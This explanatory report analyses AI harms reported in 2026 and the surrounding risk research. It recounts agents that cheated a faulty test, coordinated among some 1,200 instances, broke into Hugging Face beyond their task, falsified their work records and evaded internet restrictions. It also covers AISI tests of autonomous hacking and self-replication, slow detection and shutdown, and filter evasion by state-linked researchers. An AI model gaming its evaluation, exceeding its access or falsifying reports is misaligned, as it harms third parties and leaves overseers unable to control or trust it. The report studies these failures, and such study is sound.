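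The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that faults in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and that these agents looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

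Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's staff concluded that they wanted the answers to the test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. In both explanations, nobody had asked for the attack. METR gives examples of agents that noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it.

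According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also altered some private source code, but the change never reached the live product. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, and it rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords and keys.

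The damage was therefore small for an intruder with that much access. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did put one service out of action a week before the attack on Hugging Face, when they overloaded an internal software store at OpenAI.

Some details may change. METR had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

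### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its hacking tests. It found that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations, according to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026). The models reached a live database, scanned thousands of machines on the internet and published a malicious software package, which Anthropic said ran on 15 systems. Google later disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

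The Anthropic and Google cases are borderline examples of autonomous AI harm, because the companies had told the models to break into something but nobody had directed harm at the three organizations. In both cases, mistakes in the set-up put real targets within reach. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so the model treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that the model carried on after noting in its reasoning that something was wrong.

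Such accidents were rare in Anthropic's records, with three victims in more than 140,000 runs. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI's covers any unauthorized action and Anthropic's covers only successful break-ins.

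In other cases, nobody had asked the models to hack anything. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обошли защиту сайтов и вывели криптовалюту с чужого кошелька* (2026), describes four incidents from June that OpenAI disclosed in October. In two of them, models told to collect information from websites bypassed access restrictions. One took login details from a government statistics site and downloaded data it had been blocked from accessing. In another incident, a model that was updating a trading application used someone else's account to pay for a transaction. The account held only worthless test tokens, which the model cited in its reasoning as a justification.

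The most serious known case of this kind involved the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *The Tireless Threat*, a newsletter article about AI agents, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed the breach at the United Nations. An OpenAI agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, three months after it detected the activity. The known harm is a loss of confidentiality, since the portal is not used to treat patients. It is less clear how sensitive the files were. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the state of California alleges that the company's agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

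OpenAI's agents also posted 53 images that users had uploaded to public websites, and the company can't tell whose they were. Other incidents did no apparent damage. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026) lists failed attempts to break into a US Education Department website and Canada's national archive, although the researchers who found the Canadian attempts could not confidently trace them to OpenAI. It also describes how a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but their system marked the tip as spam.

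The total number of incidents is unknown. In a complaint filed on 16 November 2026, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by then. It replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that AI companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these must be much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

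Two further reports may not concern autonomous harm. Spain's data protection authority announced its first breach blamed on an AI agent acting on its own, which changed personal records and accessed invoices. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) notes that the account comes from the affected organization and still needs analysis. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* relays a security consultant's claim that agents stole a company's data and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified the claim. Encrypting files is a common way to extort money, which suggests that a person was behind the attack.

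### What controlled tests measure

The harm AI systems have done is a poor measure of how much they could do, because none of the agents in these incidents appears to have been trying to cause as much harm as possible. Controlled tests are a better measure, since testers can give a model a harmful goal without putting anyone at risk.

One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need well over a working day to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model that never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts. Several stronger models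 have appeared since.

A 32-step chain magnifies small differences in reliability. If every step were equally hard and the model had one try at each, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. A rate of 98% would raise the chance of finishing to 52%. Repetition also helps. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would have a chance of

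1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because the first failed attempt might lead security staff to close the gap that the second would have used. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The attack on Hugging Face provides some of the missing evidence, because Hugging Face is a real company with its own security staff and the agents still took administrator-level control.

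In September 2026, AISI reported a simulated test in which AI models carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, the attacker corrupts software that other organizations then install, so a single break-in can reach thousands of victims. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The targets were outside the models' assigned task, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off.

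These percentages reflect both a model's ability to carry out an attack and its tendency to start one unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored lower because it was less able or because it started fewer attacks, so 6.3% does not show how often it would succeed if instructed to attack. A simulation also leaves out the people who maintain real software and might notice the change, and a completed simulated attack does not show how much damage a real one would do in dollars or lives.

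AISI also tests for self-replication, which would let a system keep running after its developer switched it off. The tests cover four abilities: getting money and computing power, copying the model's own trained parameters out of the developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and staying there. The best model in AISI's 2025 study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions, this fell to 9 of 20.

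AISI concluded in 2025 that no model it had tested posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the conclusion is out of date. The tests examined most of the steps in self-replication separately, often with simple security. A system that can do each step in a test may still fail to do them all in sequence against a company that is trying to stop it.

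### Comparison with criminal groups and states

Criminal groups have done far more damage with cyberattacks than AI systems acting on their own. In 2024 one group disabled Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of medical payments in the United States. Pharmacies and hospitals could not process claims for weeks, and the attackers took data on about 190 million people. The parent company, UnitedHealth, put its costs at about $3 billion. After criminals attacked a blood-testing company in London the same year, a hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

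NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017, is probably the costliest state cyberattack on record. It spread by itself to companies with offices there, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug manufacturer Merck, and made their computers unusable. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, but officials never published a detailed calculation, and other estimates are lower. Ten billion dollars is only just above the lowest sum that could count as equivalent to a thousand deaths, so even this attack barely qualifies as mass harm.

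The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to matching these attackers in skill than in the damage they did. They found weaknesses that nobody had known about and took control of a company's internal systems in less than a day. A criminal group with the same access would usually steal everything of value or encrypt it for ransom. Several hundred such agents could probably do as much damage as a competent criminal group if they tried, at least to a company no better defended than Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that they could do as much to a power grid or a hospital network.

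NotPetya also shows that a cyberattack can do enormous damage without an intelligent system directing it. The program spread because thousands of companies ran the same software with the same weaknesses, and it reached well beyond Ukraine. An AI system would not need to outwit every victim to cause harm on this scale, but it would need to release something that destroys data and spreads unaided, which the agents of 2026 had no reason to do.

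### Copies, speed and coordination

A violent group has to find recruits, win their trust and keep them from talking. Aum Shinrikyo had 10,000 members in Japan, but only a small fraction took part in its crimes. A company can start thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same skills. Within a few hours of the first message on the board the July agents used, more than 50 agents had joined. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of those active on the board were taking part in the attack.

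Copies also share weaknesses, so the same mistake can defeat all of them, and a defender who learns how to stop one may be able to stop the rest. About 1,200 agents worked for days on the false assumption that the scorer would check their methods, and having so many agents did not help them find the error.

The agents worked faster than people and without rest. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute around the clock. Many ordinary security measures rely on attackers getting tired. For example, a website that locks an account after several wrong passwords slows guessing so much that most people give up. *The Tireless Threat* argues that such measures are much less effective against a system that doesn't tire.

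Coordination let the agents do things that none could have done alone. METR describes one agent that acted as organizer and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR examined at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the organizer. The agents developed signals for claiming a job, blocking an action and telling others to stop. To get results that would help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Human groups also divide work and make sacrifices, but they rarely organize hundreds of strangers within three days.

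### What limits an AI system acting alone

An AI system without a robot or a human helper can act only on what is connected to a computer network. This rules out most of the ways people have killed in large numbers. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 RAND report, which found that turning a model's advice into a working biological weapon would still take expertise and physical laboratory work. A system could pay people to do such work or trick them into it, but each of them might refuse, make a mistake or call the police. Power stations, water plants and hospitals are connected to networks, so a purely digital attack could still kill people.

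Computing hardware is another constraint. The most capable models need specialized chips, which are expensive and mostly sit in large data centres. The July agents controlled some of Hugging Face's machines, but the models were still running on computers under OpenAI's control. The agents' activity fell sharply after many of them stopped running early on 12 July, when nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack. METR could not find out why they stopped. To keep running without its developer, an AI system would have to copy itself to other hardware and hide the electricity and computing power it used. Smaller open-weight models can run on much cheaper machines, but they are less capable.

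Developers can switch a system off only if they notice what it is doing. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an earlier round of the same test, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over its internal software store, and it shut the store down. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this second breakout also went undetected. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

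Even then, OpenAI did not find and shut down the last active version of the model family until 29 July, although all the versions were on its own systems. The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A company that relies on such records to supervise its agents could miss an attack in progress.

OpenAI reacted faster in September, but not fast enough to make shutdown a reliable limit. On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for about two more hours before people intervened. Stan (2026) reports the total time in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The July agents took over several groups of machines in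 less than 13 hours, so the same delay would have left them time to do much of the damage.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for the second time in two months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July had proved insufficient. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that OpenAI has since resumed training, but these models will have no internet access until it has stronger safeguards. Such isolation reduces what an agent can reach, but it has to end when a company sells the model to customers who want it to use the internet.

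### Whether an AI system could exceed a state

AI systems in 2026 have far less destructive capacity than a nuclear-armed state. Researchers disagree about how much harm later systems could cause. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate overheating of the climate. They judged that some people would survive a nuclear war because humanity is so numerous and widely spread. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive. They could not rule out extinction, but they considered it immensely difficult to bring about and expected it to take long enough for people to respond.

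According to the RAND study, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as a goal, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of deception, since agents falsified records, but no evidence that any agent wanted to kill people. The fourth requirement may be the hardest to meet, as no current system could run power stations and replace broken chips without people.

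Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about advanced AI, argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They see no reason for intelligence to stop at the human level. In their view, a system much more capable than any person could run in many copies, earn or steal money, and hire people who did not know whom they were working for. It could also invent technology that people would not understand and stay hidden until it no longer needed human help. They do not claim to know exactly how it would win, but they compare this to chess, where a player can be sure of losing to the best program without being able to predict its moves.

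The chess comparison holds only if the less skilled side has no advantage large enough to make up for the difference in skill. Chess players start with the same pieces, but an AI system would start with almost no physical resources, while its opponents would have armies, factories and control of the electricity supply. Intelligence also can't remove every delay, because experiments take time and factories take months or years to build. States would have AI systems of their own too. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a sufficiently capable system would see these obstacles and would not act until it had overcome them. Both sides of the debate agree that today's systems are too weak to win such a conflict, so evidence from those systems can't show who is right.

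A system could also cause as much harm as a state without building its own weapons, if a government gave it control of the state's weapons or if it deceived leaders into using them during a crisis. It would then need far less ability than Yudkowsky and Soares describe, although it would still depend on officers and machines to carry out the orders. RAND's conclusion about extinction is not very reassuring here, because a nuclear war between the major powers could kill billions of people and still leave survivors.

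## What AI systems add to the people who use them

An AI system does not have to act alone to add to the danger, because people can use it to do more harm than they could manage without it. Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success, or in the harm they can do, that comes from using an AI system. Researchers usually express it as a ratio:

uplift = chance of success with the AI system ÷ chance of success without it.

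A person without a chatbot still has search engines, textbooks and instructional videos, so a fair experiment compares people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Uplift expressed as a ratio can mislead if the two chances being compared aren't given. If an AI system raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and an expert team's from 30% to 45%, the novice's uplift is 4 and the team's is 1.5, even though the team's chance rose by 15 percentage points and the novice's by 0.3.

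Uplift takes two forms. AI can give novices skills that other people already have, which increases the number of people able to carry out an attack but not the severity of the worst possible attack. It can also help experts or states do things that nobody could do before, which raises the maximum harm anyone can cause. Most published experiments test novices, and the most careful ones concern biology, where a single successful attack could start an epidemic.

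### A laboratory trial with novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work, so a METR researcher joined the non-profit Active Site to test this directly (METR, 2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to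 choose, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). This difference shows neither that AI made people worse nor that it had no effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to complete the tasks. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

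After the trial ended, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimates a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a fivefold uplift from the AI models of mid-2025 very unlikely for people like the participants, but a twofold uplift is still plausible. Even a modest gain on each task could matter in an attack that requires several steps, because the gains multiply.

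Partial progress also suggests a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% of people managed to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More than half of the people with only the internet succeeded, even though this task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

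The work was easier in the trial than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. The trial may also have understated what AI can do. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. An attacker might practise for much longer than the eight weeks participants had.

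No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared yet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in the year. Joe Torres, who led the first trial, said newer models seemed less likely to invent the kind of plausible but wrong answers that had ruined many participants' work. The 2025 result covers one generation of models, and several stronger ones have appeared since.

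### Why written tests give higher numbers

The non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI companies use widely. Its questions are like those a virologist faces when an experiment has gone wrong. Experts averaged about 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Without AI, the novices scored 5.1%, so AI multiplied the score by more than five. Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or by a factor of about 3.4. The paper reports that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Only ten people took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, although each answered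 many questions.

The scoring makes these gaps look wider than they are. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is *q*⁶. Under these assumptions, experts who score 22% judge about 78% of statements correctly, and a model that scores 58% judges about 91% correctly. The novices' rise from 5% to 28% corresponds to a rise from about 61% to 81% of statements judged correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

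Companies also report results on different versions of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that include images. It states that the test measures relevant knowledge of virology but not the ability to misuse biology from beginning to end.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why high test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. One is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. The other is that a novice at a laboratory bench may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War biological weapons programmes, also warns in Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. In the trial, the people who used AI most did no better than those who used it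 least.

Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models can give more accurate answers and still not solve this problem, but a system that watches the work through a camera and comments on it might solve part of it.

One test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of the uplift can come from finding information. When the researchers gave all participants the paper that a long task was based on, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test had some faults, including a missing instruction, so the result is tentative. If the result holds, AI helps most when users don't know where to look, and a library or a knowledgeable friend could provide some of the same help.

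### Experts and state programmes

Trained biologists can catch some of the errors that stop novices, so they may get more out of the same model. Anthropic has tested this with people who have doctorates. Hindustan Times reports that those who used Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet. Every plan still contained errors that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas, and one evaluator found that Mythos had recommended steps that would guarantee failure.

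Such tests measure what experts can do on paper in a short time. AI companies' records also show what experts are trying to do with AI in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All of the work also had possible peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers.

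In one case, scientists sought help with a proposal to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes a painful and sometimes long-lasting illness, so that it would spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, but the platform the scientists had used to reach Claude later began sending refused questions to less restrictive models. Another researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, so the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases concerned toxins.

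Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want to use its models and evade its restrictions to do so, not that a biological attack is imminent. The published cases also give little information about how much the models helped. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of a month saves an experienced group some time, but the proposed experiments will still take months or years. Faster analysis and better choices of experiment would help more, but an outsider can't tell how much of that help the researchers received.

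Filippa Lentzos of King's College London considers skilled state programmes the most serious concern at present. According to Enikos, a Greek news site summarizing a Guardian analysis, she argues that AI strengthens the expertise such programmes already have but does not remove the need for it. They also have laboratories, dangerous samples and people who can check a model's advice by experiment, all of which a lone novice lacks. The Enikos article also describes a 2025 case in India in which the authorities alleged that a doctor and others had asked chatbots about making the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

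The heaviest use of AI by skilled groups would be the hardest to recognize, because a virologist's questions look like ordinary research, unlike those of a novice who asks how to kill many people. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The thresholds that developers use

AI developers' safety policies distinguish between novices and experts. Each policy sets thresholds of AI ability at which the developer must add protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's main thresholds.

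| Threshold | Who gains the ability | What the model would make possible | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making and using a known chemical or biological weapon | Anthropic protects its leading models as if they had reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | More capable attackers, such as teams with expert help | A new weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19 | Mythos 5 had not crossed it, in Anthropic's judgement of June 2026 |
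| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | OpenAI has applied this level since ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical (biology and chemistry) | Experts, or the AI system itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the work without people | None announced |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Attackers who lack the staff to work on a large scale | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was the first |
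| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Anyone who can direct the system | Finding and exploiting serious weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the first |

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology concern the first form of uplift, in which more people gain an existing ability. CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level for biology concern the second. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attacks can cover both, because a system that breaks into well-defended targets by itself would help both novices and states.

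A developer may treat a model as having reached a threshold as a precaution, without proof that it has. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI strengthened their protections against biological misuse because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training. The laboratory trial could not rule out such help either, so its results are consistent with these decisions. OpenAI also compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while the trial compared it with the internet of 2025, so a model could meet OpenAI's threshold and still add little to what people can find with a current search engine.

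The evidence about CB-2 is harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its protections could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. Three months later, it said tests had shown that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. In about a year, the uncertainty has therefore shifted from whether the models can help novices to whether they can help experts. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own products, and nobody outside the company has enough access to check them fully.

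Safeguards reduce uplift only for people who cannot get around them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of participants with AI reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, although the models dated from 2025 and the questions came from tests rather than real plots. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards entirely.

### From test results to the risk of an attack

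A developer who learns that an AI model helps 10% more graduates make a virus still has to work out how much more likely that makes an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to estimate this. Righetti wrote the report for GovAI, an AI policy research organization, and is also a senior author on the laboratory trial. His risk model covers only epidemics that an individual or a very small group starts with an engineered virus.

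Righetti divides the world's technically educated people into those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and others. For each group, he estimates its size, the share who could make a virus, the share who could carry out an attack without being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. He multiplies these estimates together, then multiplies the result by the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and by the number of deaths if it does.

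In his main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps people plan an attack. The table gives his central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Before the rise in AI ability | After it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
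| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000 to 305,000) |

The central estimate is that the epidemic, if it happens, would kill 2.5 million people. At a constant yearly rate, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would rise from about 1.5% to 10%. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at roughly $100 billion. In a further scenario, AI also helps people identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic, and expected deaths reach 50,000 a year.

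In the main scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because most of the people who gain this ability have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try. He assumes about 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with doctorates and 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates, with the graduates' rate doubling once AI makes success look more likely.

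Nobody has the data to check those rates, because too few people have attempted such an attack and abandoned secret plans leave no record. If the true rates are a tenth of Righetti's, the risk is also a tenth of what Righetti calculated. The arithmetic is still useful because a critic has to say which number is wrong and by how much.

Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2,000 expected deaths before the rise in AI ability, and 0.6% and 8,000 after it. These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers could see his model and numbers, so the agreement supports his estimates less than independent estimates would.

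The estimates also depend on an improvement that no experiment has yet demonstrated. In the laboratory trial, completion of the core tasks was slightly lower with AI. The upper end of the trial's interval corresponds to a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 17%, close to the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario. The trial therefore makes such an improvement unlikely for the models of mid-2025 but does not quite rule it out. The trial was also a simplified exercise with a harmless virus, which is easier than what his scenario describes.

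Other forecasters expect a smaller effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The two forecasts do not measure the same thing, because human-caused outbreaks can include laboratory accidents, which would happen without any help for terrorists. The forecasters' views moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates.

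National security specialists are more worried about the near term. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 of them. Seventy per cent thought that AI already increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat came from less-skilled actors and states, nearly the opposite of Lentzos's emphasis. A respondent could agree with the survey's statement and still think the increase is small, so the 70% can't be compared with Righetti's percentages.

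Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, raised both forms of uplift on 13 October 2026. He said that, of all the ways people could misuse AI, he gave most weight to its potential to change the stakes on existing or new biological weapons, though he described this as "not yet realised". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that he worried about AI helping relatively unsophisticated attackers if safeguards fail, and separately about AI generating pathogens nobody has seen before. MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to scout targets and improve their attack methods. McCallum also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will separate "the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. McCallum may know of plots that researchers don't, but he published no evidence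 that others could assess.

### Cyber attacks with AI

Cyber attackers need no laboratory, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself. Evidence of real uplift is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to others. This is a clear case of uplift for a novice, since the seller could not have written the ransomware alone.

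From December 2025, an unidentified attacker spent about a month breaking into Mexican government agencies with Claude's help. The security company Gambit Security, which found records of the attacker's conversations with Claude, reported that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including files linked to 195 million taxpayer records. That exceeds Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of people. Some of the named agencies said they had found no break-in.

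One person breached several Mexican agencies in a month with AI's help, but people had done as much without it, so the breaches don't prove large uplift. In 2022 the activist group Guacamaya took about 6 terabytes from Mexico's defence ministry, 40 times as much data as this attacker took. The agencies may have been easy targets. The AI-assisted breaches show that AI can do much of the work in a serious intrusion, but not how far the same attacker would have got without it.

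By 2026, skilled groups were using AI throughout their operations. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognized one of the operation's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it escaped detection. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

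Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. Its cases are better evidence about labour than about individuals in general. The company chose the most notable cases it had found, can see only what people do with its own models, and has no matched group of attackers who did not use AI. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these models existed. Anthropic separately examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but a ban does not mean an attack succeeded.

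Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way to break such claims into parts. They build models of nine kinds of cyber attack. In each, the expected damage in a year depends on four quantities:

expected damage = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from a success. They call an increase in the number of attacks volume uplift and an increase in the chance of success efficacy uplift. A third kind, target uplift, is the ability to attack victims who are larger, richer or better defended. With 0 for the case without AI and 1 for the case with it, volume uplift as a ratio is

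(*N*₁ × *A*₁) ÷ (*N*₀ × *A*₀).

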